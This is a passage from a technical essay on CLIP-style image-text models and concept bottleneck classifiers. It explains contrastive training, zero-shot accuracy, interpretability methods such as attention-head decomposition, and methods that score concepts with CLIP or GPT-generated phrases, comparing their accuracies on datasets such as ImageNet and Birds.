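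p(caption j | picture i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. The loss for picture i is −log p(caption i | picture i), the cross-entropy with the picture's own caption as the right answer. The same calculation down the columns gives a loss for finding the right picture for each caption. Training minimises the average of the two losses, which is why the combined loss is called symmetric cross-entropy.

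Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and a zebra picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with a caption about a tiger and 0.1 with one about an apple. At τ = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. At τ = 0.01 the right caption gets a probability of more than 0.999, and the loss is close to zero. Training adjusts τ along with the encoders. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01.

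To reduce the loss, training moves the zebra picture's vector towards its own caption and away from each other caption in proportion to that caption's probability. The tiger caption has a higher probability than the apple caption and so moves the vector more, which means the image encoder has to learn what distinguishes zebras from tigers. A large batch is more likely to contain such similar captions. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, doubled the batch of a CLIP-style model to about 64,000 pairs and gained 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet, though this also doubled the number of examples the model processed.

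### How the text encoder writes a classifier

CLIP classifies an image by matching it to class names, just as it matched images to captions in training. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The classes change at every step, so CLIP never learns a fixed list, and a user's new list of bird species or products resembles the problems it trained on.

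A trained label classifier stores a row of weights for each class, whereas CLIP's text encoder computes each row from a text describing the class, using the same parameters for every text. Training on captions about giraffes, forests and striped shirts therefore adjusts the parameters that later process "a photo of an okapi", though the training data may well have included captions about okapis too. The user computes the rows once for a list of classes and reuses them for every image.

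CLIP's accuracy depends partly on the wording of the text, including phrases that aren't evidence about the class. ImageNet has one class for cranes that lift loads and another for cranes that fly, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. In a dataset of pet breeds, "boxer" means a dog, but the word can also mean an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that writing "A photo of a" before each class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings from 80 such templates, including "a photo of a big" and "a photo of a small", added another 3.5 points.

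### Zero-shot accuracy in 2021 and since

In 2021, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 11.5% for an earlier system of this kind. CLIP thus equalled the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on ResNet-50's features for each of 27 datasets. CLIP did better than these classifiers on 16 of the datasets, without training on any of them.

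CLIP was more than 20 points ahead on car models and kinds of food, and more than 10 points behind on flowers and aircraft types. It was also weak on satellite images, lymph node tumours, German traffic signs and counting objects. Radford and colleagues doubt that a zero-shot test is meaningful for tasks such as recognising tumours, since almost no human could pass it without training. That objection is weaker for counting objects and recognising traffic signs, which people can do without special expertise.

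Another comparison keeps CLIP's image embeddings and changes only the source of the classifier's weights. On the median dataset, a classifier trained on labelled images needed about five images per class to match one whose weights came from the text encoder. With the full training set, the trained classifier was usually 10 to 25 points better. The embeddings therefore contain information about the classes that is not captured by weights made from the class names, much as Panousis and Marcos found for attributes.

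Training a classifier on one dataset can, however, lower accuracy on others, and this may be the best argument for using CLIP as it is. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven datasets besides ImageNet, including sketches and objects photographed in unusual ways. Networks trained on ImageNet do much worse on these than on ImageNet, and CLIP reduced that gap by up to 75%. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's labels then raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the other datasets fell slightly. Radford and colleagues could not say why. Anyone who trains a label classifier on top of CLIP, with or without concepts, has reason to check for the same effect.

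Matching images with text has since become the dominant way to train general-purpose image encoders, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained *SigLIP 2* on 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. Their loss treats each entry of the similarity table as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the image and text belong together. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this change removes the dependence on batch size. Meta's Perception Encoder keeps CLIP's loss and trains a larger network on 5.4 billion pairs, then briefly on videos.

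The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the largest version of each newer model. The CLIP figures come from Tschannen and colleagues and are for a version with lower image resolution than the one that reached 76.2%.

| Test | CLIP (2021) | SigLIP 2 (2025) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions) | 69.9% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
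| Types of aircraft | – | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Satellite images | – | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | – | 31.5% | 41.1% |

On ImageNet, the newer models are as accurate without labelled photographs as CLIP was with them in 2021. They are also fairly accurate on aircraft and satellite images, two of CLIP's weak areas. Even the better model still gets most wild species wrong, and rare species are one of the main reasons for wanting to recognise unseen classes. SigLIP 2 is still a common choice in 2026. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image encoders by how well they work when connected to a language model, and SigLIP 2 variants take the first nine places.

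### Coordinates without meaning

All these models decide by comparing dot products. In a large CLIP model, each class's score is the sum of 768 products, one per coordinate. In the largest Perception Encoder, it is the sum of 1,280. Anyone can print these products, but Ozdemir and colleagues call the embeddings entangled, and a short calculation shows why the products would not explain a decision.

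Take a rotation matrix R, which leaves the lengths of all vectors and the angles between them unchanged. Such a matrix satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. If R rotates both the image embedding v and the text embedding t, then

(Rv) · (Rt) = vᵀRᵀRt = v · t

Every similarity stays the same. Class probabilities, in the form that *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives for models of this type, depend on the embeddings only through these dot products, so they don't change either. The zebra photograph from the introduction makes a small example. Here R turns the plane by about 37 degrees:

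| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| "a photo of a zebra" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| "a photo of a tiger" | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Zebra score | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | 0 + 0.96 = 0.96 |
| Tiger score | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

The first coordinate contributes half of the zebra's score before the rotation and nothing after it, yet the original and rotated classifiers give the same answer for every photograph and every class name. A statement such as "coordinate 1 was responsible for half of this decision" therefore reflects the choice of axes.

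As with a bottleneck trained on class labels alone, the training loss doesn't determine which axes the model uses. The loss depends only on the similarities, and each of CLIP's encoders ends in a linear projection that could absorb R, so the rotated model is another CLIP with the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour a model in which one coordinate stands for stripes. Some axes may still end up special in practice, because the training algorithm adjusts each weight separately.

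Rotating all the image and text embeddings together changes their coordinates, but the similarity between the embedding of the word "striped" and that of the photograph stays the same. Methods that explain CLIP through concepts therefore work with text directions and ignore the coordinates.

### Neurons and written words

The rotation argument applies only to the shared space at the end of the two encoders. Earlier in the network, non-linear functions act on each unit separately, so a rotation there would change the output. Individual units inside the network can therefore have a stable meaning.

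Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such units in one of the smaller CLIP models. They searched for the pictures that activated each neuron most and generated artificial pictures that did the same. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, they could readily interpret most of the neurons they examined. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. They called neurons of this kind multimodal.

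CLIP can recognise some things that have no neuron of their own. The researchers noticed that it could often tell when a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they found no neuron for the city. They also could not break this recognition down neatly into parts such as "California" and "city". They suspect that a direction across many neurons, or some more complicated structure, carries the information. Even a long list of well-understood neurons can therefore omit whatever determined CLIP's decision about a particular image.

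Because the neurons respond to written words, text in an image can make CLIP misclassify it. A neuron for finance responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and Goh and colleagues got CLIP to classify a poodle as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. The Decoder describes another of their examples, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". They call these typographic attacks, which require only pen and paper.

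The iPod answer is partly defensible, because the photograph does show the word and the list of classes had no entry for an apple with a note on it. A fuller description might have matched better than either single word. But a user who sees only the label "iPod" and a score can't tell whether the label came from the shape of the object or from the handwriting.

### Word order and attribute binding

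Another weakness of the matching task is that it gives the text encoder little training in word order. Among 32,768 captions from all over the internet, hardly any two will contain the same words in a different order. A text encoder could therefore give "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" the same vector, and the loss would barely rise. Radford and colleagues' pseudocode lists a text encoder that ignores word order as an alternative to the transformer, the kind of network they mainly used.

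CLIP-style models tend to be weak at attribute binding, which means connecting each property with the right object. A bird with a red crown and a white breast might therefore also score highly for the concept "red breast". A common remedy is to train with hard negatives, which are captions altered so that only the order or pairing of the words is wrong. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) proposes a training method without hard negatives that improves how models handle such combinations, and reports that zero-shot ability does not suffer.

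### Splitting a score among attention heads

The most detailed account of how CLIP builds an image embedding comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches, and in each layer several attention heads collect information from them. Every layer adds its result to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum of contributions, apart from a normalisation step that the method handles separately. With c(l, h, i) for what head h in layer l contributes from patch i, the similarity with a text t becomes

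v · t = Σ c(l, h, i) · t + (other terms)

where the sum runs over layers, heads and patches. The other terms come mainly from blocks between the attention layers. To measure their importance, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each block's direct contribution with its average over many images. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the attention layers mattered much only for the last four, which contain 64 heads.

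They then labelled these heads with text. Their algorithm starts with about 3,500 descriptions, most written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the output and repeats the search on what remains. When they kept only the directions of 60 descriptions per head and replaced everything else with its average, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet.

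For some heads, the top descriptions share an obvious theme, such as colours for one head, shapes for another, and numbers and groups of people for a third. Many other heads have no clear role. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied the procedure to several CLIP models, used ChatGPT to name each head's theme, and found that the larger models mixed their themes less.

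Gandelsman and colleagues also used the labels to reduce errors caused by misleading backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to misclassify a waterbird on land. The researchers switched off the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as responding to location. For one model, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so part of the gain doesn't depend on knowing what the heads do. For the largest model, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

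Grouping the contributions by patch gives a map of the image regions that raised the score for a text. When used to outline the labelled object, these maps got 75% of pixels right, against 70% for the best earlier method. They should be read with some care, because *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes an "inverted-explainability bias" in image-text models of this type and questions whether the patches of a vision transformer must be readable at all. A map also shows where the evidence is without identifying it. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the evidence could be the stripes, the colours or the outline.

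Sparse autoencoders, which became popular as a tool for studying language models, offer a way to look for meaningful directions without a prepared list of texts. The method learns a large dictionary of directions dₖ and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. It does so by minimising

‖v − Σₖ aₖdₖ‖² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

where the second term keeps most of the weights aₖ at zero. Rotation is no obstacle here, because the dictionary can rotate along with the embeddings. But the directions come without names. Somebody has to look at the images that activate each one and think of a description, which may fit only some of them.

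### Inspecting the model afterwards, or asking in words

One could argue from this research that CLIP doesn't need a bottleneck, because researchers can study the finished model, find a fault such as its reliance on backgrounds, and repair it without restricting the model to a list of concepts. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this for typographic attacks. It identifies the attention heads that pass written words on to the final embedding and switches them off, which makes CLIP much more robust against such attacks without retraining. The repair doesn't protect every system that uses CLIP, because those that connect it to a language model often also read the patches, which still carry the text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) continues work on this problem.

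These repairs change how the model treats every image. They help a developer who suspects a general fault and has test images that reveal it. A radiologist reading one x-ray wants to know why this knee got this grade, and she would have to read 3,840 descriptions, 60 for each of 64 heads.

She could instead put questions to the model in words. With plain CLIP, this means comparing the image with a phrase such as "an x-ray with a bone spur". *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, a 2026 paper, feeds a written instruction into the image encoder. One version reached 68.18% on ImageNet with the instruction "Classify the main object", compared with 49.32% without any instruction. The instruction evidently changes the embedding a great deal, so an answer about bone spurs would come from a different embedding than the one that produced the grade. The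 answer could be correct even if bone spurs had no effect on the grade. The same problem applies to a language model that looks at the image and writes an explanation.

Plain CLIP uses one embedding for both purposes, which avoids that difficulty but leaves another. In the zebra example, zebra beats tiger by 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36. Suppose that the word "hoofed" has the embedding (0, 1), so that its similarity with the photograph is 0.8. How much of the lead of 0.36 is due to hooves? The lead is the dot product of the photograph with the difference between the two class texts, which is (−0.2, 0.6). Two invented vocabularies can express this difference exactly:

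| Words available | Difference between the class texts | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| "hoofed" (0, 1) and "striped" (1, 0) | 0.6 × hoofed − 0.2 × striped | hooves 0.48, stripes −0.12 |
| "hoofed" (0, 1) and "grazing" (−0.6, 0.8) | ⅓ × hoofed + ⅓ × grazing | hooves 0.27, grazing 0.09 |

Both rows add up to 0.36 and describe the same decision. The similarity of 0.8 for hooves is also the same in both, so it can't show which share is right. That share depends on which other words the explanation may use, and CLIP doesn't supply a list of its own.

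Deleting the "hoofed" direction from the photograph's embedding doesn't isolate the effect of hooves either. The deletion leaves (0.6, 0), which lowers the zebra's score to 0.48 and keeps the tiger's at 0.6, so the answer changes to tiger. But the similarity with "grazing" also falls, from 0.28 to −0.36, because the two words share part of their direction. In a concept bottleneck model, the user can set the score for hooves to zero without changing any other concept score.

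## Letting CLIP supply the concepts and training only the classifier

CLIP can score an image against any phrase, but it doesn't supply the phrases. In Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to name the concepts and CLIP to score them. Nobody has to fill in a million concept labels for birds, and the only labels left to collect are the class names. They propose the method for large datasets for which no one will ever write concept labels. For small medical datasets that already have concept labels, they still recommend using those labels, because CLIP is weak on such images.

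### Getting a list of concepts from GPT-3

For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice because the answers vary. Each prompt included two example answers, such as a list of features for "goldfish", to show the desired format. The answers for "scuba diver" included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

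The combined answers contain duplicates, class names and things that no photograph shows, so they go through five filters. The table shows these filters applied to the list for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and automobile. The list starts with 177 phrases.

| Reason for removing a phrase | Threshold | Examples removed | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
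| Too long | More than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close to a class name | Text similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "a plane" | 164 |
| Too close to another phrase | Text similarity above 0.9 | "the ocean" (close to "the sea") | 154 |
| Low CLIP scores on the training images | Average of the five highest scores below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| The new concept layer fails to reproduce it | Agreement with CLIP below 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

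The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that are absent from the training images, but it removed "legs" from the concept list for a dataset with many images of horses, deer and dogs. The filter measures whether CLIP responds strongly to a phrase, and CLIP responds weakly to these low-resolution images even when they show the concept.

Filtering barely changes accuracy, which was 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none, but it greatly changes the explanations. Without filters, the three phrases with the largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

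GPT-3's main advantage over older sources is coverage. When Oikarinen and colleagues took the phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, instead, accuracy on most datasets fell only slightly, but on the 200 bird species it fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on names like "Groove billed Ani".

### Training a concept layer to imitate CLIP

Label-free CBM starts from a finished network, called the backbone, which need not be CLIP. It adds a linear layer with one unit per phrase and trains that layer to imitate CLIP's scores. Let pⱼ be the list of CLIP's similarities between phrase j and every training image, and qⱼ the list of unit j's outputs on the same images. After rescaling both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximises

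sim(pⱼ, qⱼ) = (pⱼ³ · qⱼ³) / (‖pⱼ³‖ ‖qⱼ³‖)

where the cube applies to each entry separately. The rescaling means that a unit only has to rise and fall with CLIP's scores, without matching their size. The cube concentrates the comparison on the images with the strongest scores. Suppose that one of five images shows stripes and the rescaled scores are 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the unit agrees perfectly, the striped image supplies 80% of the dot product without the cube and 99.9% with it.

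Oikarinen and colleagues tested this measure on the last layer of an ImageNet network, where the correct name of each unit is known. The cubed version named 63% of the units correctly on average, compared with 10% for plain cosine similarity.

The last step fits the label classifier. With the backbone and concept layer frozen, it minimises

Σᵢ L_Y(W h(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ Σ |w|

where h(xᵢ) is the vector of concept scores for image i, W the table of class weights, b a constant for each class, and w runs over the entries of W. (The actual penalty also has a very small term for large weights.) Penalising absolute values pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set λ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 weights, which for ImageNet leaves 34,550 out of about 4.5 million. The surviving weights often make sense. "Citrus fruit" counts for both oranges and lemons, while orange and yellow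 colours separate the two.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.80 | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Ordinary network with few weights per class | 82.96 | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Label-free CBM, all weights allowed | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 48.25 | 74.09 |
| Label-free CBM, few weights per class | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |

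On ImageNet, the concept layer lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and limiting the number of weights lowers it by another two. On scenes, nearly the whole loss comes from the limit. But the limit is hard to give up, because without it the ten largest contributions account for almost none of a decision, which depends instead on the remaining 4,500 or so concepts.

"Label-free" means only that the method needs no concept labels. The label classifier needs a class label for every training image, and in the bird experiment the backbone had already learned from the class labels of the same 200 species.

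The explanations also depend on chance. A second run of GPT-3 for ImageNet produced 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. The resulting model was almost as accurate (71.89% instead of 71.95%), but the two models' explanations for the same prediction, such as that a picture shows a monastery, could use quite different concepts.

### Other ways to score a concept

A layer that imitates CLIP also learns CLIP's mistakes, such as the cat's tail that scores highly in photographs of faces. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to get scores without CLIP. They leave the backbone frozen and look for each concept as a direction in its embedding space. For "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images, one with stripes and one without in each pair, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector c at right angles to this boundary is the concept's direction,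 and the score of an image with embedding f(x) is

f(x) · c / ‖c‖²

The example images can come from another dataset. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from a separate medical collection. They measured the probability that a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, which was 0.947 for the resulting model and 0.963 for the original network. The gap was wider on lesions from a different source, where the resulting model scored 0.736 and the original network 0.821.

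If the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as the direction, without any example images. On CIFAR-100 this version reached 60.0%, compared with 52.0% for directions from example images, but it also used 527 concepts instead of 170, which may explain the gain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of a melanoma.

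Concept labels can also come from an object detector. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image. If the detector draws a box with high enough confidence, the image gets a positive label for that concept, and the concept layer then trains on these labels much as it would on human ones. The method drops phrases that never produce a box, including some, such as "loud music", that Label-free CBM had kept. The paper reports gains of 4 to 51 percentage points over earlier methods when each class may use only about five concepts.

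Their labels share a weakness with the bird annotations of Koh and colleagues. For each image, the detector receives only the phrases the language model wrote for that image's class. If "long legs" is on the horse's list but not the zebra's, no zebra photograph can get a positive label for long legs. The labels depend partly on the class and not only on the pixels, so a model can take the same shortcut of recognising the class first and inferring the concepts from it.

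Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep CLIP but object to using one embedding for the whole image, which they consider too coarse for details such as white bars on a wing. Their model, CoAt-CBM, learns a query vector qᵢ for each concept. The query determines how much each patch of the image contributes to that concept's own embedding eᵢ:

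αᵢ = softmax(K qᵢ / √d), eᵢ = Vᵀ αᵢ

K and V are learned transformations of CLIP's patch and whole-image embeddings, d is the length of the query, and αᵢ contains the weights of the patches. The concept score is the cosine similarity between eᵢ and the phrase's text embedding. Each concept's score can then depend mainly on the relevant part of the image, such as the wing for wing bars.

CoAt-CBM also has an extra loss that pushes the concepts listed for an image's class above all other concepts. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, judge whether the highest-scoring concepts were relevant to each picture. On birds, it judged 72% of them relevant with the extra loss and 38% without it, while class accuracy hardly changed (89.1% and 88.5%). On CIFAR-10, the figures were 90% and 10%, again with almost identical accuracy. Class accuracy is therefore a poor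 guide to whether the concept scores fit the image. The improved scores also warrant some caution, because the loss treats every concept on the class's list as present, whether or not it appears in the photograph.

A small number of human labels may be a better remedy. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) have experts label a few images, then use a Gaussian process to extend those labels to the rest. It predicts an image's labels from those of labelled images with similar embeddings from a vision-language model. They report more accurate concepts than models guided by the vision-language model alone, even when experts label as little as 1% of the data. This fits the advantage that Panousis and Marcos found for detectors trained on human labels.

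*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes two other successors, one that works with both whole images and patches and one that predicts the location of each concept. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a method that turns any trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP or human annotation, while preserving the classifier's predicted probabilities.

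### Choosing concepts and filling the gaps

Label-free CBM keeps every phrase that passes its filters. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, are more selective. Their method, LaBo, collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, splits them into short phrases and removes the class names. For each class y, it then picks a fixed number of phrases C from the candidates S by maximising

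α Σ D(c) + β Σ max cos(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c. D(c) measures how well a phrase discriminates between classes. To compute it, Yang and colleagues average CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, divide each average by the total over all classes to get that class's share, and add up share × log(share) over the classes. Suppose "black and white stripes" has average similarities of 0.3 with zebras, 0.1 with horses and 0.1 with donkeys. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and D is −0.95. "Four legs", with an average similarity of 0.2 with all three animals, has a lower D of −1.10.

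The second sum adds up, for each candidate s, its similarity to the closest chosen phrase. This favors variety, because a second phrase about stripes adds little once the first has been chosen. The algorithm repeatedly adds the phrase that raises the total most.

LaBo uses CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores and trains only the label classifier. It starts each class off with higher weights on the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it. Before training, a class is thus little more than a written description, much like the attribute lists of Lampert and colleagues. Yang and colleagues compared the result with a linear probe, here meaning a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets, by the number of labelled images per class:

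| Accuracy (%) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.69 | 65.13 | 72.33 | 77.38 | 81.53 | 87.38 |
| LaBo | 63.35 | 68.10 | 72.08 | 76.19 | 79.11 | 85.72 |

The descriptions help a great deal when there is one photograph per class. By four photographs per class they no longer help, and beyond that the concepts slightly reduce accuracy.

Even a well-chosen list can omit something that matters. Oikarinen and colleagues mention pairs of snake species that differ in fine patterns for which there are no easy words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deal with such gaps by adding a second path, called a residual, which runs from the embedding straight to the classes. They first train the concept model, freeze it, and then fit the residual r to whatever errors remain:

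class totals = W h(x) + r(f(x))

On CIFAR-100 with CLIP concepts, the residual raises accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%, close to the original network's 70.1%, but the concepts no longer explain the whole decision. In the zebra example from the introduction, the totals were 3.3 for zebra and 0.45 for horse. A residual that adds 3 to the horse's total changes the answer to horse, and no concept explains why. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged, though they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Yang and colleagues object that the hybrid is effectively a concept model averaged with an ordinary one. Their objection seems right for any decision that the residual changes, though a user can identify those decisions by switching the residual off.

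In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Gu tried to name the missing information as well. Half of the concepts in their model, HybridCBM, are phrases from GPT-3.5, and the other half are vectors that training adjusts freely. Additional losses keep these vectors different from one another and similar in distribution to the embeddings of real phrases. A small language model trained to turn CLIP embeddings into text then writes a phrase for each vector.

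With five concepts per class, average accuracy on ten datasets rose from 83.21% with phrases alone to 86.78% with learned vectors alone, close to the linear probe's 87.09%. However, GPT-4o judged only 46% of the learned vectors' names relevant to the bird photographs, similar to the 49% for GPT-3.5's phrases. When Liu and colleagues removed the additional losses, almost none of the names were relevant, but accuracy barely changed (84.60% without the losses, 84.54% with them). The learned vectors are also about twice as similar to the class names as the phrases are (average cosine similarity of 0.40 against 0.19), so some of them may simply restate the class name.

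Discover-then-Name (Rao and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings before it uses any prepared list of words. It then names each direction the autoencoder has learned after the word with the closest text embedding, and trains a linear classifier on the named directions. The concepts therefore come from what CLIP encodes rather than from what GPT-3 associates with a class. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider image embeddings a richer signal than similarities with text, but say that working from them loses the grounding in a named vocabulary.

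Their own method, CHOQOLATE, tackles the opposite problem, a list with too many overlapping concepts. It replaces the weighted sum in the label classifier with one that also contains pairs. For concept scores u between 0 and 1, each intermediate unit computes

Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ + Σⱼ<ₗ [ bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ) ]

with weights that are never negative and add up to one. A weight on max("hair", "muzzle") treats the two as substitutes, while a weight on min requires both. Related concepts tend to gather in the same unit, and a second layer of the same form turns the units into class scores. The compression has a price when there are many classes. With eight units for 200 bird species, CHOQOLATE reached 34.2%, and the best competing method under the same limit reached 35.8%.

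### Comparing the trained classifiers

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the backbone often matters more than the concept method. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the published code for three of these methods on the same 12 datasets with the same small CLIP model. One of the three methods, CDM by Panousis and colleagues, selects a few concepts for each image.

| Method | Average accuracy on 12 datasets |
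|---|---|
| Linear probe on CLIP, no concepts | 78.98% |
| CDM | 76.39% |
| Label-free CBM | 74.87% |
| LaBo | 74.04% |
| CLIP with class names only, no training | 53.73% |

Passing decisions through named concepts lowers accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points here. Yamaguchi and colleagues were testing their own method against these, so they had no particular reason to tune the competitors. Even so, the loss is small next to the 20 points or more that all three methods gain over untrained CLIP by learning from labelled images.

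The average obscures the result on ImageNet, where Label-free CBM with a CLIP backbone scored 58.00%, while CLIP alone, given only the class names and no further training, scored 61.88%. Label-free CBM had been trained on more than a million labelled images, with some 4,000 GPT-3 phrases as its concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 71.95% for the same dataset, but they used a backbone that had already learned ImageNet's classes from labelled photographs. CDM scored 62.52% with the same phrases, so Label-free CBM's low score is due at least as much to its method as to the phrases.

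Zhong and colleagues provide a more recent comparison with a larger CLIP model:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 87.26 | 85.48 |
| Post-hoc CBM, no residual | 80.16 | 56.21 |
| Label-free CBM | 81.05 | 79.01 |
| LaBo | 86.05 | 81.96 |
| HybridCBM | 86.22 | 84.25 |
| CoAt-CBM | 89.19 | 89.13 |

LaBo scores well above Label-free CBM here but scored slightly below it in the test by Yamaguchi and colleagues, so the order of the older methods isn't settled. Some of the figures for Label-free CBM may also come from a different backbone. Zhong and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 86.42%, almost exactly what Oikarinen and colleagues got in 2023 with a much weaker CLIP model, while every other method in the comparison scores at least 97%.

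CoAt-CBM is the first model in this group to clearly beat the linear probe, averaging 90.00% against 86.80% over all its datasets. The bottleneck may still reduce accuracy, since CoAt-CBM also trains on the patches, while the linear probe uses only CLIP's frozen embedding of the whole image. A fairer comparison is with a version of CLIP that Zhong and colleagues adjusted to each dataset without concepts, which averaged 87.14%. CoAt-CBM beats that too, but nobody has shown what accuracy the same attention to patches would reach without the concepts.

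### Why the list of classes is still fixed

None of these changes helps a model recognize an okapi without having seen one. GPT-3 can describe the animal and CLIP can score a photograph against the description, but the label classifier still needs labelled photographs of every class, as in the model of Koh and colleagues. If describing the okapi requires a new phrase, the user of a Label-free CBM also has to retrain the concept layer and the label classifier.

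LaBo comes closest to solving this problem, because it uses GPT-3's phrases to set each class's starting weights. One could have GPT-3 describe the okapi too, and use the resulting weights without training them. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and always trained on at least one image per class. The classifier would also have to compare the okapi's score with scores from classes whose weights had been fitted to photographs. The same mismatch led earlier attribute methods to assign almost every unseen animal to a seen class.

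Tan removes the restriction on concepts, so that users can change the list after training. A little algebra shows how this is possible in a space that images and texts share. Let w be the trained weight vector of a class and t₁, t₂, … the text embeddings of any phrases the user likes. If some coefficients a₁, a₂, … give w ≈ Σₖ aₖtₖ, then for an image embedding v

w · v ≈ Σₖ aₖ (tₖ · v)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of concept scores. A user who wants to know whether hooves matter can add "hoofed" to the list of concepts and solve for the coefficients again, without any images. But the calculation starts from w, which exists only for classes with labelled training images, so adding concepts gives new explanations only for those classes.

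In continual learning, new classes arrive in stages and the model has to learn them without forgetting the old ones. Yu and colleagues (2025) apply concept bottlenecks to this setting. A zoo could add the okapi years after building its classifier and keep the same kind of readable reasons, but it would first have to collect and label some okapi photos.

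## Rebuilding each image from named concepts at test time

The fourth approach to the trade-off doesn't train a label classifier, because CLIP's text encoder already supplies weights for any class name. Instead, it expresses CLIP's comparison of images and class names in terms of concepts. Most methods do this by rebuilding the image's embedding as a mixture of phrases and comparing that mixture with the class names.

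### Mixing the names of known classes

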